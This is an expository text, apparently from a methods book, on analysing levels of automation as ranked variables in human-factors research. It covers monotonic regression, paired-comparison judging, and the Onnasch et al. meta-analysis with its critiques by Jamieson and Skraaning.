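A crossed design uses its participants efficiently. With 20 people in each cell, the experimenter can compare the 40 people who had messages with the 40 who didn't, and use the same 80 people to compare approval with automatic action. Detecting whether one factor changes the effect of the other takes about four times as many people for a difference of the same size, because the estimate is a difference between two differences and so has a larger random error.

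The number of cells also grows quickly, and crossing all four dimensions of the ten-level scale would take 96. An experimenter usually has to choose two or three dimensions and keep the others fixed. The findings then apply only at those fixed values, so a result about messages on a slow task may not hold in an emergency.

Some experimenters have varied level and another aspect of automation independently. Kaber's 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, combined five levels with different schedules for switching between manual and automatic control, and tested them on 30 people. Level and schedule affected different outcomes. "More automation" could have meant a higher level or more time with the automation switched on, and a design that raised both together could not have separated their effects.

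*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes an experiment with 40 people on automation that sometimes takes over a task and sometimes gives it back. The experiment crosses four stages of information processing with two degrees of authority for the computer, which could either suggest a switch or impose one. The four stages can be treated as unordered categories, so the design doesn't require deciding whether automating a decision ranks above automating the search for information. Authority has only two values, so uneven spacing isn't an issue.

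### Letting the data set the distances

An experimenter who trusts the order but not the distances can estimate the distances from the results. Bürkner and Charpentier developed a regression model for this purpose. If there are *D* steps between the lowest and highest conditions, the effect of going up *x* steps is

*b* × *D* × (*ζ*₁ + *ζ*₂ + … + *ζ*ₓ).

Here *b* is the average change per step. Each *ζ* is the share of the total change that happens at one step, so none can be negative and they add up to 1. Ordinary regression on ranks is the special case in which all the shares are equal.

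For the dispatchers at levels 2, 5, 6 and 10, the scores fall by 22 points over three steps. An exact fit gives an average change per step of *b* = −7.3, with 18% of the fall at the first step, 73% at the second and 9% at the last. Renumbering the levels does not change this result as long as their order stays the same. The fit also shows a designer that most of the fall occurs at the second step, where approval changes to veto. A slope of −2.9 points per level does not show this.

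The model is Bayesian, so its estimates combine the data with a prior, which is an assumption about which values are plausible. Under the default prior, every possible set of shares is equally likely, so the steps are equal on average but very uncertain. In a small experiment, this prior pulls the estimates towards equal steps.

Bürkner and Charpentier demonstrate the method on data from 420 patients with chronic pain in several parts of the body. Clinical staff had rated each patient's difficulty in moving around from 0 to 4, and the patients had reported their own physical health. Reported health fell by an average of 2.7 points per category. The four steps accounted for 38%, 11%, 36% and 15% of the fall, so the categories were not equally spaced in their effect. But the estimates were imprecise, with a plausible range of 23% to 55% for the first share. An experiment with 30 students and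 ten levels would give very imprecise estimates of its nine shares.

In simulations, Bürkner and Charpentier compared the new model with ordinary regression, a model that treats the categories as unordered, and several others. They used between 50 and 1,000 observations and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. When the true effect was linear, ordinary regression predicted best and the new model was close behind. When the true effect was uneven but always in one direction, the new model did as well as the others or better. When the effect changed direction, the new model did worse than models that allow such changes.

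That last result matters for Endsley and Kaber's finding on joint generation. If the true scores are 80, 60 and 80, a model that can only rise will fit about 70, 70 and 80, and one that can only fall will fit about 80, 70 and 70. In both cases, the condition that scored 60 looks no worse than one of its neighbours. An experimenter should therefore also fit a model that treats the levels as named conditions, and check which model predicts better.

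An order can fail this kind of check when another predictor is added, as happened with the patients. The ordered model predicted slightly better than the model with named categories when difficulty in moving around was the only predictor. After Bürkner and Charpentier added difficulty in walking, health no longer fell steadily with difficulty in moving around, and the named categories predicted slightly better. They suspect that the overlap between the two difficulties caused this, along with influences they hadn't measured. An analysis of levels of automation runs a similar risk if it also includes a related variable, such as how many messages people received.

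The model estimates distances between the effects of the levels, not between amounts of automation. Suppose the same dispatchers rated their workload at 80, 50, 45 and 40. Then 75% of the fall in workload would come at the first step, compared with 18% of the fall in recovery scores. Each set of shares could be correct for its own outcome, but we couldn't use either to work out how much more automated level 5 is than level 2. An experimenter can therefore use the model without assuming that the levels form an interval scale, but can't use its estimates to show that they do.

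### Asking judges to compare systems

A more direct way to find out whether people can rank systems by automation is to ask them. An experimenter could describe ten systems to a panel of judges, present the systems in pairs, and ask which one in each pair is more automated.

A judge's answers form a ranking only if they contain no circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. Ten systems make 120 groups of three, and about 30 would be circular if a judge answered at random. A judge with only one or two circles probably has a ranking in mind and made a few mistakes. If most judges go in circles over the same systems, those systems may have no order.

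A panel can also be inconsistent even when each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three systems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two judges then put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The experimenter therefore has to check each judge's answers for consistency before combining them by majority vote.

The experimenter can test for more than order by asking a judge to compare differences. Suppose the judge ranks four systems A, B, C, D from least to most automated and thinks the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from C to D. If the judge has consistent distances in mind, the gap from A to C must be larger than the gap from B to D, because each adds the gap from B to C to one of the original two. A judge who repeatedly says the opposite can't be using an interval scale, whatever numbers we assign to the systems.

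The same test works for ratings that experimenters collect as outcomes. Researchers often ask people to rate their trust in an automated system, for example from 1 to 7, and then average the ratings. If a rise from 2 to 3 doesn't mean the same increase in trust as a rise from 6 to 7, the average can depend on the numbering, as the hospitals' average levels did. An experimenter can ask people to compare differences in trust between pairs of systems and check whether their answers are consistent in the same way.

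The experimenter would do better to ask judges separately about how much work the computer does and how much control the person has, because the silent autopilot ranks differently on the two. Judges should also work from descriptions without level numbers, or they may just repeat the published order.

The results could guide the choice of analysis before the main experiment. If the judges agree on the order of the systems but not on the size of the gaps between them, a trend test is justified but a regression on the level numbers isn't. If they can't agree on the order of two systems, the experimenter can still include both but should treat them as named conditions.

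## Level as a ranked variable in meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to see whether they share a trend. Experiments on levels of automation tend to use different tasks and conditions, so anyone combining them has to decide which condition in each experiment was more automated.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey treated level of automation as a ranked variable. They were testing the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall farther. It predicts that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but lowers situation awareness and makes people perform worse when it fails.

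Their independent variable was degree of automation. They didn't believe that anyone could measure distances on such a scale, so they used only ranks.

### What counted as more automation

Onnasch and colleagues used four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked conditions by three postulates:

- A higher level at the same stage is more automation.
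- A later stage is more automation.
- Higher levels at a greater number of stages are more automation.

They describe the resulting comparisons as dominance relationships, but the second postulate can rank two systems even when neither dominates the other. Suppose one computer judges how serious each emergency call is and leaves the choice of crew to the dispatcher. Another chooses the crew after the dispatcher has judged the call. Neither dominates, because each automates a stage that the other doesn't. The postulate still ranks the second computer higher, because choosing comes after judging.

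This makes no difference if the second computer also judges the calls, because it then does everything the first one does. Onnasch and colleagues say that automation of a later stage usually comes with automation of the earlier ones. When it doesn't, the postulate is a decision to give later stages more weight.

If each of the four stages is either manual or automated, dominance orders 65 of the 120 pairs of systems, as it did for the four cockpit features. Adding the postulate that moving automation from one stage to a later one also counts as more automation raises this by 45 pairs, to 110 (92%). A computer that only carries out actions still can't be ranked against one that does everything except carry them out.

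Onnasch and colleagues set aside pairs in which one system has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. They say that ranking these systems would require an interval or ratio scale, and that none of the 18 experiments included such a pair.

### Turning results into ranks

One author ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving manual control rank 0 and the automated conditions ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two other authors checked the ranks.

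These ranks apply only within an experiment. Rank 2 in one experiment may involve a different amount of automation from rank 2 in another, so the method doesn't need a common list of levels. This is an advantage because the wording of the levels varies so much.

The meta-analysis also ranked the outcomes, because few of the experiments reported effect sizes. Two conditions received different ranks if their results differed significantly, and otherwise they tied. For example, if one of three conditions did significantly better than two that tied, it received rank 3 and the others 1.5 each.

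The ranking therefore depends on how many people took part. Suppose recovery scores fall by 12 points between two conditions, and scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 20. With 10 people per condition, the difference is 1.3 times its standard error and isn't significant, so the conditions tie. With 60 people per condition, it is 3.3 times its standard error, and the conditions receive different ranks. The smaller experiment counts as showing no effect and the larger one as showing a perfect trend, although the drop was the same size in both.

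Significance tests can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three conditions score 70, 64 and 58, and only differences of at least 10 points are significant. The first ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, but the first and third differ. No set of ranks can represent this, for the same reason that we couldn't treat the incomparable flats as ties.

When an experiment measured the same kind of outcome in several ways, Onnasch and colleagues merged the rankings into one. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, for example, the number of boxes dealt with and the number missed both measure routine performance.

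We can simplify Kaber and Endsley's account into one ranking for each measure, with the two best levels first (2 and 3 for boxes dealt with, 7 and 8 for boxes missed), manual control last and the other seven levels tied in between. The correlation between level and performance is then −0.16 for boxes dealt with and 0.47 for boxes missed (counting fewer misses as better). Merging the two rankings hides the fact that low levels did best on one measure and higher levels did best on the other.

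### How Kendall's tau works with few conditions

For each experiment and outcome, Onnasch and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between the rank of automation and the rank of the outcome. The usual version of tau that allows for ties is

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *B*).

Here *C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one has the higher outcome, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower outcome. *A* is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and *B* is the number that differ in outcome.

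With three conditions there are three pairs. If the two less automated conditions tie and the most automated one does better, then *C* = 2, *D* = 0, *A* = 3 and *B* = 2, so *τ* = 2/√6 = 0.816. This value appears four times among the 18 experiments, twice as a positive number and twice as a negative one. Other values that recur in the results also come from simple patterns:

| Conditions | Outcomes, from least to most automated | Tau |
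|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second is better | 1 |
| 3 | Two tie, third is better | 0.816 |
| 3 | All differ, one neighbouring pair in the wrong order | 0.333 |
| 4 | Three tie, fourth is better | 0.707 |
| 4 | Two tie, the rest improve in order | 0.913 |
| 5 | Four tie, fifth is better | 0.632 |
| 5 | Three tie, the rest improve in order | 0.837 |

If only the most automated condition differs from the rest, tau is √(2/*n*) for *n* conditions. It falls from 1 with two conditions to 0.45 with ten, although no pair contradicts the trend. Adding intermediate conditions that make no difference therefore lowers tau for the same finding.

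With two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or 1. It is set to 0 by convention when all the outcomes tie, because the formula then gives 0 divided by 0. An experiment with many conditions can also have a tau of 0, if as many pairs of conditions follow the trend as go against it.

Onnasch and colleagues then averaged the taus, counting every experiment equally. With 16 experiments, the average rises by 1/16, or 0.063, if the result of a two-condition experiment moves from just short of significance to just past it. Reversing one of the 45 pairs in a ten-condition experiment with no ties moves the average by only 0.003.

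Averaging the taus also reintroduces distances, because it treats a rise from 0 to 0.5 as equal to a rise from 0.5 to 1. Many differences between taus come from the number of conditions and participants, not from how strongly automation affected the participants.

### The pooled results

Onnasch and colleagues used a one-tailed t test, which checked only whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

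| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | t | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 4.03 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | −2.18 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on a secondary task | 8 | 0.29 | 2.02 | 0.042 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | −1.28 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −1.81 | 0.049 |

Three experiments also measured the secondary task after the automation had failed, and none found an effect.

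The result for routine performance is the strongest, with 12 of the 16 taus positive, three zero and one negative. The evidence for harm is weaker. Without the one experiment whose tau for return-to-manual performance is −1, the average tau weakens to −0.25 and the one-tailed p rises to about 0.065.

The published p for workload appears to be wrong. With 12 experiments, a t of −1.28 has a one-tailed p of about 0.11, twice the printed value. Onnasch and colleagues do describe the trend as weak. As automation increased, workload fell in six experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two, with taus of 0.80 and 0.91.

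The result for situation awareness just misses significance at the 5% level. With 11 experiments, t has to be −1.812 or lower, and the published value is −1.809. Recalculating from the individual taus gives p = 0.0503.

Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that ranks can't show whether the trade-off between routine performance and failure is linear, and that counting results only as significant or not may underestimate the trends. They also say that experimenters need to do much more work before anyone can put degree of automation on a scale with distances between levels.

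Some of their conclusions still go further than ranked data can support. They write that each step up in automation seems to increase the risk when people return to manual control, but an experiment can have a negative tau even if only one step did any harm.

They also conclude that there is no clear optimum. Suppose three dispatch systems have these invented scores, and the last two columns weight them by how often the automation fails:

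| System | Routine score | Score after failure | Average, 5% failures | Average, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | 60 | 70 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Middle | 80 | 68 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
| Most automated | 85 | 40 | 82.8 | 76.0 |

Routine performance rises at both steps and performance after a failure falls at both, so the taus are 1 and −1. The middle system is best if the automation fails 20% of the time, but the most automated system is best if the failure rate is 5%. An intermediate level can therefore be best even when the two trends are perfect and opposite. Finding that level requires the sizes of the gains and losses, which the ranks leave out.

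### Did every experiment have a clear order?

The claim that none of the experiments contained an unrankable pair of levels is doubtful, because Endsley and Kaber's experiment included all three unrankable pairs from their list.

Batch processing and shared control are the clearest exception. Shared control automates more of generating options, which belongs to the stage of choosing an action, while batch processing automates more of the next stage, implementation. Onnasch and colleagues said that pairs like this were absent.

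The other two pairs, which both involve the rigid system, differ in generating and selecting options. The four-stage model puts both activities in one stage, so these pairs don't break the rule about stages. But someone still has to decide which condition has the higher level within that stage, and the postulates include no method for doing so.

The choice of ranking has little effect on tau in this experiment. Any other permissible ranking reverses at most two pairs in the published order. Each reversal changes *C* − *D* by 2, so without ties tau moves by at most 4/45, or 0.09. Ties in the outcome make the denominator smaller, which raises the largest possible change to 0.15.

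The published tau for routine performance is 0.637. If all ten levels had different ranks, only one set of pair counts gives this value. Of the 45 pairs, 29 differ in outcome, and the more automated level does better in 26 and worse in 3, which gives (26 − 3)/√(45 × 29). Reversing two pairs would move tau by at most 0.11, to 0.53 or 0.75. The trend would still be clearly positive, and the average over 16 experiments would change by less than 0.01.

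Such a small change can still matter when a result is close to the line for significance, as the one for situation awareness is. Kaber and Endsley found that students understood the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than at the other six. Treating these as two tied groups gives the following taus:

| Place of the rigid system (level 7) | Pairs for the trend | Pairs against | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
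| Below blended decision-making | 24 | 0 | 0.73 |
| As published | 23 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Above automated decision-making | 22 | 2 | 0.61 |

The meta-analysis lists a tau of 0.597 for situation awareness in this experiment. If that value moved by the same 0.06, the pooled p would be about 0.045 with the rigid system ranked highest and 0.056 with it ranked lowest. The average would barely change, at −0.30 or −0.29. So a judgement about one level in one experiment could decide whether the meta-analysis reports that automation significantly lowers situation awareness. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the size of the average than to whether p is below 0.05.

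### Professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning have "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method supports conclusions about the effects of automation, though they don't say what the questions are. Their main objection is that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four used military personnel with no expertise in the task.

They therefore listed the results of these four separately and added their own research on nuclear plant operators. A 2018 slide set by Jamieson and Skraaning, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, adds two nuclear experiments to the list. Both used computerised procedures, which help operators work through a prescribed series of steps.

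| Participants | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel without expertise in the task | −0.82 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | Not measured |
| Nuclear operators, first experiment | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear operators, second experiment | 0 | 1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning predicted that removing the four experiments from the meta-analysis would strengthen its results for simple laboratory tasks. The published taus support this prediction. The average tau for routine performance is 0.66 in the 12 experiments with students and 0.05 in the other four. For situation awareness, it is −0.40 in eight experiments with students and 0 in the other three.

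But four taus that range from −0.82 to 1 are too few to show that automation has no effect on professionals. Onnasch and colleagues had looked at the type of participant and concluded that it didn't account for the trade-off. The tasks also differed in many ways, so expertise may not explain the difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning say that they followed the method of the meta-analysis for their nuclear results. Under that method, a tau of 1 with four conditions requires all six pairs to differ significantly. If the tests share one estimate of random error, this requires an F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with random variation, of at least 13. The slides give an F of 2.68 for situation awareness in the second experiment, which is well below that minimum.

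The first experiment has three conditions and a tau of 1 for routine performance. A tau of 1 would need an F of about 10, but the slides give 6.80. Under the significance rule, neither entry could be higher than 0.82. The corrections affect both sides of the argument, because the first entry supports the lumberjack effect and the second contradicts it.

A footnote to the situation awareness entry cites a linear contrast, which tests whether the averages follow a straight line across the conditions. This test can be significant even when no two neighbouring conditions differ significantly, so it doesn't establish the ranks the method requires.

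Adding the two nuclear experiments changes the pooled tau for situation awareness from −0.29 to −0.17, or to −0.19 if the second entry is 0.82. Neither average is significantly below zero. The first nuclear experiment may not belong in a list of professionals. The table lists its participants as licensed operators, but according to another slide, most were engineers.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed a 1998 nuclear simulator study in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. The simulator recorded how often and for how long its automatic devices acted, and how often operators took over from them manually. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the experts' classification from these records.

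They tried several indices. One subtracted the number of manual replacements from the number of automatic actions, another did the same with durations, and others combined the two or treated each kind of device separately. None matched the experts' classification, and choosing among the indices could justify almost any classification of a scenario.

Suppose automatic devices act 40 times for a total of 10 minutes in one scenario, and 15 times for a total of 50 minutes in another. The first scenario is more automated by number of actions, and the second by duration. Without a reason to prefer one measure, we can't rank the two scenarios.

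Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether levels might be an abstraction with no basis in reality. The 1998 study supports a narrower conclusion that a scenario, like a whole plant, may have no single level. The study's designers had also deliberately let the level of automation vary with the task to keep the scenarios realistic.

### The 2020 exchange

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a full-scale simulator experiment with licensed nuclear crews, apparently the second one in the table. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which contradicts the lumberjack effect. Neither workload nor performance in failures changed in the way the effect predicts.

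Wickens, Onnasch and Manzey, three of the meta-analysis's authors, replied with a new colleague in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Several of their five objections affect how a ranked meta-analysis should include the experiment, though none concerns the ranking method.

They point out that the failure was in the plant, where a valve didn't close, and that the procedure system, the automation meant to help operators deal with it, never failed. The meta-analysis counted performance as routine when the automation worked and as return-to-manual when it broke down. By that definition, the operators' handling of the valve was routine performance, although Jamieson and Skraaning call it failure performance.

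This may explain an inconsistency between the two publications. The 2018 table gives this experiment a 0 for routine performance, whereas Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the 2020 article that the experiment included no measure of routine performance. Adding a 0 to the 16 taus for routine performance would lower their average from 0.51 to 0.48, while a blank would not change it.

Wickens and colleagues also suspect that eight crews in each counterbalanced condition were too few to reveal an effect. A non-significant result from a small experiment is indeed weak evidence of no effect. But the meta-analysis ranked non-significant differences as ties, which is why many of its taus are 0. If the nuclear zeros are uninformative because the samples were small, so are the zeros from small student experiments.

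The two sides also disagree about the measure of situation awareness. Operators were asked which plant parameters were important, but Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. They would give more weight to the operators' own ratings, which indicated more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

The choice of measures could change the value entered for the experiment in a pooled analysis, because the meta-analysis merged all indicators of situation awareness into one ranking. Suppose four conditions rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the questionnaire and 4, 3, 2, 1 on the ratings. The average rank is 2.5 in every condition, so the experiment enters as 0. It would enter as 1 with the questionnaire alone and as −1 with the ratings alone.

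Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion about complex work. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open and call for more experiments of the same kind. They acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, because few such data existed when they wrote it.

### Cut-offs and common scales

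Onnasch and colleagues also used a cut-off to look for the point at which automation becomes risky. They selected six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. In these experiments, the average tau for return-to-manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall.

They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once the automation starts choosing actions. But only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Those two had taus of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the Berlin research group that Onnasch and Manzey belonged to. The other seven experiments that measured it had an average tau of −0.17. The difference is large enough to justify a new experiment, but two results are too few to establish a general boundary.

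A cut-off requires only that every system above the line be more automated than every system below it, not that every pair of levels be in order. Endsley and Kaber's ten levels allow nine cut-offs of the form "level *k* or higher", from level 2 to level 10. Six of them select the same systems under every permissible ranking. The other three, at levels 4, 7 and 8, do not, because each divides an incomparable pair.

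For example, a review that included only systems at level 7 or higher would include the rigid system and exclude blended decision-making. A reviewer who valued automated selection more than automated option generation could swap their ranks and would then include blended decision-making instead. A cut-off at level 6 would include both systems under either ranking.

Pooling studies by level number requires more than using a cut-off does, because each number must mean the same thing in every study. Level 3, for example, has different meanings in different versions of the ten-level scale. Even when the wording is identical, the studies may differ in other ways that distort the trend.

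Suppose one experiment uses an easy task and another a hard one, with these recovery scores:

| Task | Level | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 80 |
| Easy | 7 | 75 |
| Hard | 2 | 50 |
| Hard | 4 | 45 |

Recovery falls by 2.5 points per level in both experiments, one comparing levels 2 and 4 and the other levels 5 and 7. But a single regression line through all four results rises by about 6 points per level, because the experiment with the higher levels happened to use the easier task. Ranking the conditions within each experiment avoids this mistake and gives a tau of −1 in both. A regression with a separate intercept for each experiment also avoids it and estimates the size of the fall, but it assumes that the gap from level 2 to level 4 equals the gap from 5 to 7.
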